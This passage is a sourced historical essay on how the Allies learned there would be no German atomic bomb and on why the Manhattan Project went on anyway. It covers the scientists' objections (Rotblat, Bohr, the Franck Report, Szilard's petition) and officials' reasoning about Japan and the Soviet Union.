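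Heisenberg said he had been glad at heart that he and his colleagues were building a reactor and not a bomb, but he also said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied search for German nuclear work, concluded that the talk of not wanting a bomb was an excuse thought up after the war, according to the London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg*. That is probably a little harsh, since some of the relief in the transcripts sounds genuine. But the scientists believed a bomb was years away, so they never had to choose between building one for Hitler and refusing.

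### How the knowledge spread

The British were convinced by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and the Americans by the summer of 1944, according to a historical judgement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Firmer evidence came from the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far German nuclear work had got. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that by November 1944 Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, had concluded that the Germans had no bomb and would not get one soon. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) traces the American side of the search from internal correspondence.

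| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who did not | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 1942 | The German army gives up the uranium project, and Speer hears that no bomb will be ready for this war. | German officials and physicists | The Allied governments | Popp and colleagues |
| Summer 1942 | Reports from Berlin and Norway, and German journals, suggest that Germany has no bomb programme. | British intelligence | The Americans | Watson |
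| 15 December 1942 | Bush reports that "almost no real information is available" and guesses that Germany may be six months to a year ahead. | The vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff read the report. | None of them had the British evidence, if Watson is right. | Houghton |
| Summer 1943 | The British conclude that there will be no German bomb. | The British government and some of its scientists | Manhattan Project scientists, whom the British made little effort to alert | Federation of American Scientists |
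| January 1944 | American officers in London begin to work with British atomic intelligence. | General Groves and a few of his officers | The US ambassador in London, who heard a misleading account of their task | Houghton |
| Summer 1944 | American intelligence reaches the British conclusion. | Groves's intelligence staff | Most people on the project, whom Groves confined to their own work | Federation of American Scientists |
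| November 1944 | Alsos finds German papers in Strasbourg. | Goudsmit, Groves and their superiors | Most people on the project | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History |
| Spring 1945 | Alsos captures the German laboratories and scientists. | The same officials | The public, until August | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History |

### What British intelligence had by 1943

Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain, was in Berlin when Speer met the physicists. According to Watson, Rosbaud heard about the outcome within days, at a German Physical Society gathering in a restaurant, and took the news to the Norwegian resistance.

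R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, reached the same conclusion from German scientific journals. The journals had started to print papers on fission that described work from 1940 or 1941 but were submitted only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that Germany had kept the research secret while it considered a bomb, and had then let the scientists publish because it was no longer considering one. The submission dates closely match the timing of the army's review.

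In Norway, three German physicists who visited the heavy-water plant told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. A Norwegian at the plant reported that the heavy water went to only two addresses in Germany, one of them a research institute, which suggested that the Germans were using it for experiments rather than in a factory.

Peierls had also been reading the German literature for the British project, with his fellow refugee Klaus Fuchs. Popp and colleagues quote Peierls's later summary that Germany had "no crash program" and that his findings were reassuring. In 1943 the British were reading German signals about rockets, new submarines and jet aircraft, but found nothing about atomic weapons.

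Each of these signs could mislead, but they came from separate sources and agreed. Watson's further claim, that Churchill's government "knew" there would be no bomb and let the Americans keep working without telling them, is too strong for 1942. In February 1943 the British sent Norwegian commandos to blow up the heavy-water equipment, a strange risk to take if they knew there was no threat, even if Groves had been pressing for such a raid. According to Houghton, British intelligence kept looking for the rest of the war for a link between the German scientists, their raw materials and large-scale industry.

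Watson is more convincing on why the British said so little. Intelligence services protect their sources, and the two countries had fallen out over nuclear research in 1942. Some officials in London also feared that good news about the German project would weaken the Allied effort, and many wanted the bomb whatever the Germans were doing. He writes that the Americans discovered what Britain knew only at the very end of 1943. In the Federation of American Scientists' slightly different account, the British did pass something on, but the Americans did not accept it.

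### Why the Americans discounted the good news

American alarm peaked in June 1942, the month Speer met the physicists. On 1 June Szilard wrote to Compton that Germany might already have a chain reaction. According to Houghton, Szilard's evidence came from a German physicist by way of the physicist's son and then a friend in Switzerland. Three weeks later Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

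The estimates behind such warnings used almost no information about Germany. Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy water, assumed that the Germans were as efficient as the Americans and had started a year earlier. An American separation plant would take two years, so he estimated that the Germans would finish theirs in one.

Bush tried to find the German factories through their electricity supply, because separating uranium takes enormous amounts of power. By September he had given up, because Germany had plenty of electricity and a secret plant could draw on the general network without a new power station beside it.

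In September 1943 Groves took charge of all American atomic intelligence. He and his advisers had several reasons to distrust reassuring evidence:

- American scientists had seen the open German papers too, on subjects that their own government censored, and they took the papers for a trick. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Robert Furman, Groves's intelligence officer, about a German paper that suggested the Germans were very far behind. He warned that the ignorance in it might be "feigned".
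- The Allies had learned a great deal about German rockets. The British took the lack of similar news about a bomb as a sign that there was no programme, and the Americans took it as a sign of exceptional secrecy.
- Germany might have found an easier method. Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans could conceivably separate uranium in a "kitchen sink", in which case there would be no large plant to find. Groves feared that they would make plutonium quickly by exposing prisoners to the radiation.
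- Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped to the Allies in late 1943 and described a visit that Heisenberg had paid him in occupied Copenhagen. Bohr wrote after the war that the visit had left him sure Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

Groves's fear about prisoners had some basis. According to Bernstein, the firm that made most of the project's uranium plates used about two thousand women from the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Bohr's evidence was weaker than it looked, because Heisenberg visited him in September 1941, before the decisions of 1942.

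The suspicion of a trick deserved more scrutiny than it got. Popp and colleagues count some 500 wartime publications on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals, by many of the people a bomb project would have needed. Germany could easily have planted one false paper, but faking this many would have meant taking its best physicists away from the bomb project it was trying to hide. Soviet scientists read a book Heisenberg published on cosmic rays and concluded that Germany was not building a bomb.

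The Americans meanwhile acted on their fear by sending 140 bombers against the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943. The following February a Norwegian saboteur sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany, and 26 Norwegian civilians drowned. By then, according to the dating that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the British had been convinced for months that there would be no German bomb.

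### Why absence was hard to prove

A search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as it is thorough. Let *q* be the chance, before the search, that Germany has a serious bomb programme, and *m* the chance that the search would miss one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a programme becomes

*q* × *m* ÷ (*q* × *m* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose *q*, the chance that Germany had a real programme, is one half before any search. Bush's search through electricity records might have missed such a programme nine times out of ten, so finding nothing would lower the chance only to 47 per cent. A search with agents in Berlin, informants at the heavy-water plant and decoded German signals might have missed it only one time in ten, so finding nothing would lower the chance to 9 per cent.

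These figures are illustrative, but they help to explain how sensible people in London and Washington could disagree. They also affect the decision to build. In the earlier example for 1942, a serious German programme had a 0.60 chance of giving Germany a monopoly if the Allies did nothing, and the Allied project was worth starting if the overall chance of a monopoly was above 0.12. That overall chance is 0.28 after the poor search, which clearly justifies building, and about 0.05 after the good one, which does not.

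Even after a thorough search, an analyst who believes the Germans would plant false papers and rumours can learn very little from reassuring reports, because he would expect them about as often with a bomb programme as without one.

The secrecy of the Manhattan Project made it harder to learn about German work. Groves could not ask many questions without revealing that the Americans were interested. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, military intelligence officers were told nothing about atomic energy, so they could not have recognised an important clue. In late 1942 Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, two physicists working on the American bomb, proposed kidnapping Heisenberg when he lectured in Zurich, partly because talking to him might reveal the American project. The military authorities rejected the plan.

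### Strasbourg, and the doubts that remained

Groves concluded that someone would have to investigate in person. The Alsos mission started in Italy in December 1943, but the German army held the road to Rome, so the team could not reach the physicists there. James Fisk, the only scientist on the team who knew its real purpose, reported in February 1944 that the evidence he had gathered was indirect and mostly negative. One Italian said he had heard that the Germans had tried to make a nuclear explosive without success.

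Better information came from Switzerland in the spring of 1944, when Paul Scherrer, a Swiss physicist and old friend of Heisenberg, told American intelligence that the German scientists were scattering to the countryside to escape the bombing. Scherrer also said that Weizsäcker had reportedly moved to Strasbourg, in the part of France that Germany had annexed.

After the Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit's team went through papers that Weizsäcker had left behind. The papers described a project that was still doing small reactor experiments, and they showed no sign of bomb factories. Letters among them also helped confirm that Heisenberg had moved his laboratory to Hechingen, seventy miles away according to Big Think. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning late that year that the Germans had given up.

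The papers were strong evidence because Weizsäcker had not meant the Allies to read them. But they came from one man's office, and another group might have been working without his knowledge. Germany had captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide in Belgium in 1940, and in late 1944 the Allies had not yet accounted for all of it. They also knew of a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin. Alsos crossed the Rhine in the spring of 1945, and by early May it had captured most of the leading scientists and Heisenberg's unfinished reactor, which was in a cave near Hechingen.

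### Three different dates

There was no threat of a German bomb from June 1942 at the latest. The Manhattan Project, which had far more money than the German project and faced no air raids, needed three years from about that time to produce its first bombs. Even a German project that started then and kept the same pace would have finished in the summer of 1945, after Germany's surrender.

A careful analyst with the British evidence could have judged by the end of 1942 that a large German programme was unlikely, and by the summer of 1943 that it was very unlikely. An analyst with only the American evidence could not responsibly have said so before 1944. With shared intelligence, the Americans might have reached this conclusion up to a year earlier, though only if they had been willing to believe it.

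Leaders accepted the conclusion later still. Houghton credits Groves's organisation with convincing American leaders during 1944, after two years in which many of them had assumed that Germany was ahead. Preston (2017) says the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. The two accounts differ mainly over how certain the Allies had to be before they could be said to know. From the end of 1944 American leaders had good grounds to think a German bomb very improbable, and they spent the last five months of the war in Europe confirming this.

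## The case that the end of the German threat removed the reason to build

Some of the scientists who had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb decided in 1944 and 1945 that this reason no longer applied. They had accepted the race argument, and they thought it could also justify stopping. If a country builds a terrible weapon only because a rival may get it first, it should reconsider once it learns that the rival is not about to get one.

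The illustrative sum for 1942 set the cost of the project at 10 and the harm of a German monopoly at 100. Suppose that by the end of 1944 the United States had already borne four-fifths of that cost. Nothing could recover it, so only the remaining 2 counts against finishing. If the chance of a German monopoly had fallen to one in a thousand, finishing the bomb would remove an expected harm of at most

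0.001 × 100 = 0.1,

which is a twentieth of the remaining cost. Anyone who wanted to go on needed a different reason.

The objectors disagreed about what to do instead. Later accounts often merge four demands: stop the work, give warning before any use of the bomb, tell the Soviet Union about it, and put it under international control. None of the objectors pressed all four at the time.

| | Stop the work | No use without warning | Tell the Soviet Union | International control |
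|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat, December 1944 | Stopped his own | – | – | – |
| Niels Bohr, 1944 to 1945 | No | Wanted talks among the allies before any use | Yes | Yes |
| The Franck Report, June 1945 | No | Yes | Only through a public demonstration | Yes |
| Leo Szilard's petition, July 1945 | No | Yes | No | As an aim, without a plan |

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He had already thought of a fission bomb, and The Independent quotes him recalling that his first reflex was "to put the whole thing out of my mind". That August he showed his calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989) that Wertenstein found no mistake in them, said he would not do such work himself,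 and left the decision to Rotblat's conscience.

Germany overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat decided that an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using a German one. Frisch and Peierls made the same argument, but he did not yet know of their work. According to *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, a profile from the museum that holds the interview, he asked Chadwick in November for permission to begin.

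Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and saw how much money and labour a bomb required. In his 1985 article, part of which the Nuclear Museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*, he wrote that if it took the Americans so long, his fear "of the Germans being first was groundless". In 1942 Conant had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from American progress. Both inferences were reasonable. Conant had learned that a bomb was feasible, while Rotblat saw that it took industry Germany could hardly spare under bombing. Groves's remark that the bomb was really meant to subdue the Soviets added to Rotblat's unease, but he kept working because he could not be certain about Germany.

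Rotblat recalled that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin questioned the date, which was a month before the Alsos mission found the Strasbourg papers, but Rotblat was sure of it. The date fits the evidence that British and American intelligence had reached this view earlier. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," Rotblat wrote, and he asked to go home.

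The head of security at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file alleging that Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to the Soviet-held part of Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had also invented conversations, which were easy to disprove because the agents had given dates for them. The security chief admitted that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He was in fact worried about her, and the following March he learned that the Germans had murdered her.

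Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

Retellings have changed the story of Rotblat's departure. In Daniel Ellsberg's version, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation, but Rotblat mentions no such threat in his account of leaving or in the interview with Sherwin. The Independent gives Groves's remark as Rotblat's reason for leaving, though Rotblat stayed another nine months. In a 1998 interview, which a reader quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Rotblat said he had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

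More seriously, Wellerstein also reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland, and Groves had let him join the project as an exception. Late in 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go back to Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist. Brown argues that this gave Chadwick an interest in removing foreigners from the British team. Rotblat had warned that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that might matter.

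The two explanations are compatible. Wellerstein dates the French dispute to December, which, if Rotblat's dates are right, was too late to prompt his request to leave. The dispute could still explain why Chadwick, who at first told him not to leave, gave way. But nearly all the evidence about Rotblat's motives comes from what he said himself forty years later. Brown also notes that for several years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme.

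The museum calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. He did not ask the government to stop, and wrote that nobody would have expected Groves to close the project as soon as Germany was beaten. Some colleagues agreed that the work should end but stayed for their own reasons.

Groves conceded the objectors' premise. In a note quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), he recorded that he and the under-secretary of war had agreed in March 1945 that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. The following month, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he wrote that the bomb should help to win the war sooner and save American lives. That may have been a good reason to use the bomb, but the war by then was mainly against Japan, which, as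 Byers points out, the scientists knew had no means of making one.

A second reply was that the knowledge would remain even if the United States stopped. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told President Truman on 25 April that many scientists in many countries already knew parts of it. His *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) called it "practically certain" that the United States would not keep its monopoly indefinitely. If the United States stopped, another country might later build the bomb in secret. This is a strong objection to giving up the bomb permanently without an agreement, but a much weaker reason to hurry, because Stimson also thought that no other nation could catch up for some years. A pause of several months to negotiate would have used up only part of that lead.

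### Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union

Bohr did not object to building the bomb. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question at Los Alamos was whether it was "really big enough". Bohr was more concerned with what would happen after the war. Oppenheimer explained Bohr's reasoning in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) reproduces in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down when the war ended, and he expected factories that looked formidable in 1943 to be much easier to build ten or twenty years later. He thought the result would be an arms race, and that the only protection was a system of control that let each country see what the others were doing. Such openness would be very hard for the Soviet government, so Bohr wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin while the two countries were still fighting the same enemy and no one had a bomb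 to threaten with.

*Bohr Letter to UN* (1950) quotes the memorandum Bohr wrote for the two governments in July 1944. He argued that without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He also thought the allies could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. In March 1945, in a passage Oppenheimer quotes in The New York Review of Books, Bohr urged haste because an offer made after long preparation for an arms race would look like an attempt at coercion, and no great nation would accept it.

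Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took these ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and reported that the president was interested. Churchill was not interested. When Bohr saw him that spring, Churchill quarrelled with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got a chance to speak. Bohr met Roosevelt in August and left greatly encouraged.

A few weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, they rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" to seek international control. They agreed that the bomb might, "after mature consideration", be used against the Japanese, and they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood Bohr, who had wanted a private conversation with Stalin, and a public announcement only if the two sides could agree.

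Bush, who heard about the matter at the White House, did not share the suspicion. He reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work. But Bohr never reached the president again. Einstein, who had learned of his failure, proposed that they approach leading scientists in other countries themselves, but Bohr refused because it would break wartime security rules. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the leaders' note, so Stimson asked the British for one, which arrived with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The text of the note in the State Department's published records omits the point about Bohr.

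The Americans could have told Stalin that the project existed without telling him how to make a bomb. He would have learned little, which weakens the obvious objection to Bohr, that telling Stalin would help him build one. Bohr had inferred that the Russians were interested in nuclear work from a friendly invitation to Moscow, which he received from the physicist Peter Kapitza in April 1944. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to the United States with the British team, was already passing them secrets from the project.

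Bohr had no evidence that Stalin would open Soviet industry to foreign inspectors, and he was relying on the offer itself to change Soviet policy. That was unlikely to work, but a private approach would have been an easy way to find out.

Bohr was nearly alone in pressing this demand in 1944. By June 1945 the government's four scientific advisers on the bomb, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, supported it. They recommended that the United States talk to its allies about the future before deciding firmly to use the weapon. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic energy, agreed that the talks should begin at the Potsdam conference in July. At Potsdam Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned a powerful new weapon that he was thinking of using against Japan, an approach Oppenheimer called "carrying casualness rather far". By Truman's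 account, Stalin wished him luck.

### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to *The Franck Report* (2017), an article from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Ten days later seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Washington a sixteen-page objection, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They knew that people would find it strange for scientists who had started the project to resist using its product. They explained that "the compelling reason for creating this weapon with such speed" was their fear that Germany could make one and would have no moral scruples about using it.

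Most of their argument was about the next arms race. Secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic science was common knowledge. Cornering the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was likely to have some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not keep America safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They estimated that a hundred bombs, each destroying five square miles, could cripple the United States.

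Franck and colleagues argued that if international control was possible, a surprise atomic attack on Japan would ruin the trust that such control required. They proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It might still use the bomb on Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

They thought early use would be even less wise if control was impossible. They expected an arms race to begin the morning after the first demonstration. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level, while American plants would need five or six years to produce a substantial stockpile. The United States would therefore gain by keeping its rivals uncertain for as long as possible, and even a demonstration would be premature.

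This second argument should have persuaded even someone who cared only about staying ahead of the Soviet Union. It assumed that the Soviet Union would work on a bomb slowly and reluctantly until the Americans revealed that theirs worked. This was partly right, since the Soviet programme began in 1943 but Stalin made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, at the upper end of the range given in the Franck Report. The report also admitted that waiting had risks, since Congress might not pay for a secret weapon in peacetime and leaks might start the race anyway.

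Compton forwarded the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note that Byers reads as an attempt to blunt its effect. The four scientific advisers replied within days. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, quotes their conclusion that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wanted to save American lives and leaned towards the view that using the bomb would improve the chances of preventing future wars. The war with Japan was a serious reason to reject the demand for a demonstration, since fighting continued on Okinawa and planners expected an invasion of Japan to cause very heavy casualties, but it did not answer the argument that early use would shorten the American lead.

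In 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a censored version that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors removed several purely political sentences. They blacked out one so thoroughly that he could not read it until 2014, from an original copy. In that sentence, which came right after the passage about Germany, the scientists warned that early, unannounced use of the bomb might make other countries regard the United States as "a nascent Germany". Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

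### Szilard's petition

Szilard was one of the seven. In March 1945 he had written a memorandum for Roosevelt about the dangers of a world with atomic bombs, and Einstein again gave him a letter of introduction. The letter lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the president died on 12 April. Szilard was sent on to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

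In July Szilard circulated a petition among his colleagues. The first draft, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. On 4 July Szilard sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell the same day, looking for material to use against Szilard.

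Szilard softened the demand to win more support and never submitted the first draft. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. Its signers recalled their fear of an atomic attack on the United States and continued: "Today, with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

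Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the petition. At Oak Ridge, at least 67 more signed a version that asked for a demonstration. Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, counts about 152 signatures across three versions. That is a small number for so large a project, though most of its employees did not know what they were making. The army stopped the petition from circulating further at Oak Ridge, and Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos.

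A poll of Chicago scientists that month suggests the petitioners' doubts were widely shared. Fifteen per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an aide to Groves, added the two figures and reported that 61 per cent favoured military use. A magazine later added the 46 per cent to the share who preferred a demonstration in America, and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration. Both sums are correct, and they differ because the question did not define "military demonstration".

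Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until 1 August, when it reached Stimson's office. Gordon Arneson, an official there, later recorded that it went no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to give their views through the four advisers. He also noted that Truman was abroad. Stimson had returned by then, but his assistant put the petition in the secret files, and according to the Nuclear Museum neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. The government declassified it in 1958.

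Szilard's petition would probably have changed little even if Truman had read it. The Allies published surrender terms for Japan at Potsdam on 26 July, and the Japanese government declined to accept them, so Truman could have said he had met the petition's main condition. Szilard's supporters could have answered that the terms left out the emperor's future and that nobody had told the Japanese about the bomb.

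### International control

The demand for international control had the most support, some of it near the top of the government. Oppenheimer recalled that Bush and Conant saw no hopeful future without it, and that Stimson understood this too. Supporters of the project argued against stopping it on the grounds that other countries were bound to learn how to make a bomb. This was also a reason for international control, because if they were right, the United States could not protect itself for long by keeping the secret.

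Franck and colleagues suggested two methods of international control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate enough for a bomb, but that would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could let countries produce as much as they liked and track every pound, which would require more trust. Countries might also have to dilute their pure material with other isotopes, so that a cheat would need two or three years to purify it again. Either method would need real inspections, because no country could "stake its whole existence" on another's signature. Bohr went further and wanted every major industrial and military enterprise open to inspection, so that no country could build a bomb in secret.

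After the war, international control became official American policy. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for it in late 1945, and the United States submitted a plan to the United Nations the next year. The negotiations failed. Bohr had always said that the approach to the Soviet Union should come before the bomb, and by then the United States was asking the Soviets to forgo a weapon that only the Americans had. He tried once more in June 1950, with an open letter to the United Nations that asked for "an open world". The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb ten months earlier, and Truman had already ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

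## Why the work went on after the German threat had gone

By early December 1944 Groves was convinced that there would be no German bomb, according to his biographer Stan Norris in a comment on Wellerstein's blog. The work did not slow down. Officials wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan sooner and save lives. Some also expected it to strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union after the war, and some worried about explaining to Congress how they had spent about two billion dollars.

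### The war with Japan

Groves gave the war with Japan as his main reason for continuing the work. In an interview recorded for a film (Groves and Freed, 1963), he said that the United States had been losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific and expected between 250,000 and a million casualties from landings in Japan. He said he did not see how he could have faced the families of men who died after the country had the means to stop the war.

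The military timetable made this a serious reason. Groves's memoir, which Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption…* (2025) excerpts, describes a plan that the heads of the American armed services approved in July 1944. They meant to invade the southern island of Kyushu in October 1945 and attack Tokyo in December. They later moved the first landing to 1 November, and planners wanted about 1.5 million men for the final assault. At the end of 1944 Groves expected the first bomb around 1 August 1945, before either landing. If it ended the war four months ahead of the planned attack on Tokyo, then at the rate he gave it would save

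120 × 250 = 30,000

American casualties, without counting the landings.

Groves gave that rate eighteen years later, and the sum leaves out the more than 100,000 people the bombs would kill in Japan. The war might also have ended sooner anyway. Byers quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official 1946 study, which concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without atomic bombs, an invasion or a Soviet attack. Historians still dispute this conclusion. No such study existed in December 1944, when the invasion timetable was the best guide to how long the war would last.

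Groves also claimed that the purpose from the start had been to defeat Japan, or at least to end the war quickly. He wrote in his memoir that the original decision to make an all-out effort to build the bomb "was based upon using it to end the war", although people often said that the United States built it so that Hitler would not get it first. In *General Leslie Groves' Statement to the Officers about the Atomic Bomb* (1945), he recalled telling the president of the chemical company du Pont in 1942 that the first country with the bomb could end the war in a hurry.

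Stimson's own account of the decision gave the reasons in a different order, starting with the German discovery of fission and the belief in 1941 and 1942 that Germany was ahead. The documents of 1942 support him, since Conant's case for the crash programme rested mainly on Germany. But Groves took charge of the project only in September of that year, after Roosevelt had approved the work. He remembered Stimson ordering him to shorten the war, so he may never have needed the German threat as a reason to build the bomb.

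### When Japan became the target

The project's Military Policy Committee discussed the first target on 5 May 1943. According to the minutes quoted by Byers, the general view was that the best target would be a concentration of Japanese warships. The members wanted the bomb dropped over deep water, so that the Japanese could not easily recover it if it failed to explode. They preferred Japan to Germany because the Japanese "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it".

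At that time the Americans still thought Germany might be ahead. Their fear of a German bomb was a reason not to drop an American one on Germany, because German physicists might learn from a dud. Byers adds that several historians who have studied the documents found no sign that anyone systematically considered using the bomb in Europe.

Roosevelt and Churchill again tentatively named Japan as a target in the September 1944 note that rejected Bohr's proposal. In the same note, they agreed that the United States and Britain would continue developing atomic energy together, for military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat.

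Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports one piece of evidence on the other side. Groves claimed that at a White House meeting on 30 December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, Roosevelt said he was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary to make it surrender. Groves said he promised that it could be done. The offensive failed within days, and Germany surrendered before a bomb was ready. The claim is plausible, but he made it long afterwards. Even if Groves remembered correctly, Roosevelt was responding to a military crisis and had not ordered a change of plan.

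Officials had picked a Japanese target eighteen months before Alsos reached Strasbourg, which suggests that they did not look for a new purpose only once the German one had gone. They had also assumed that they would use the bomb, which many of the scientists had not. Rotblat and Robert Wilson, a young physicist who led a division at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own.

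Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, a review of a biography of Oppenheimer, recounts a conversation early in 1945 between Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, and an army major on Groves's staff. Goudsmit said it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied that if they had such a weapon, "we are going to use it".

### The Soviet Union as the next rival

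In March 1944, Groves came to dinner at the house Rotblat shared with Chadwick's family. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. In 1985 he qualified the quotation with "whatever his exact words", but in another account, quoted by Truthout, he said he still remembered the words.

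Norris has checked the story against Groves's appointment book and thinks the dinner probably took place during a visit to Los Alamos between 25 and 29 March. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Groves's later testimony makes it easier to believe. At Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing in 1954, Groves said that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the project, and that he had run it on that basis.

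Groves's testimony would put the Soviet motive in the autumn of 1942, well before the German threat had gone. But by 1954 the Cold War was at its height and Soviet spies were known to have penetrated his project, so he had reason to stress how early he had been on his guard. When Freed asked him about it in 1963, he described Russia as "a future enemy". He also gave a milder reason for his secrecy, that the American people had paid for the work and he had no right to give it to any other country. His testimony is better evidence that he wanted to keep the work secret from the Soviet Union than that he was building the bomb to use against the Soviets.

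On 23 April 1945, Groves wrote a memorandum, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), about winning the war sooner. He also wrote in it that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer" and world peace more likely. Two days later, Stimson (1945) told Truman that the lead brought a moral responsibility, and that proper use of the weapon might give the country a chance to secure world peace.

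James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, was more direct when Szilard visited him on 28 May. He worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage. Szilard, who was from Hungary, told his companions afterwards that the world would have been better off if he had been born in America and become secretary of state, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist.

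Some scientists shared the hope that an American lead would keep the peace. Arthur Compton argued in 1946 that an air force stationed around the world with atomic bombs could act as a world police force. He thought that the American monopoly would be short and that the country had a duty to use it. Compton recalled asking Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but challenged him to name an agency that could do more for it than the United States.

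This differs somewhat from the race argument. Officials had feared that Germany would get the bomb first and use it to win the war. In the spring of 1945 they did not expect the Soviet Union to have one for years, but they wanted an American monopoly for the influence it would bring. Evidence that the rival was far behind, which had been a reason to stop when the rival was Germany, now strengthened the argument for building.

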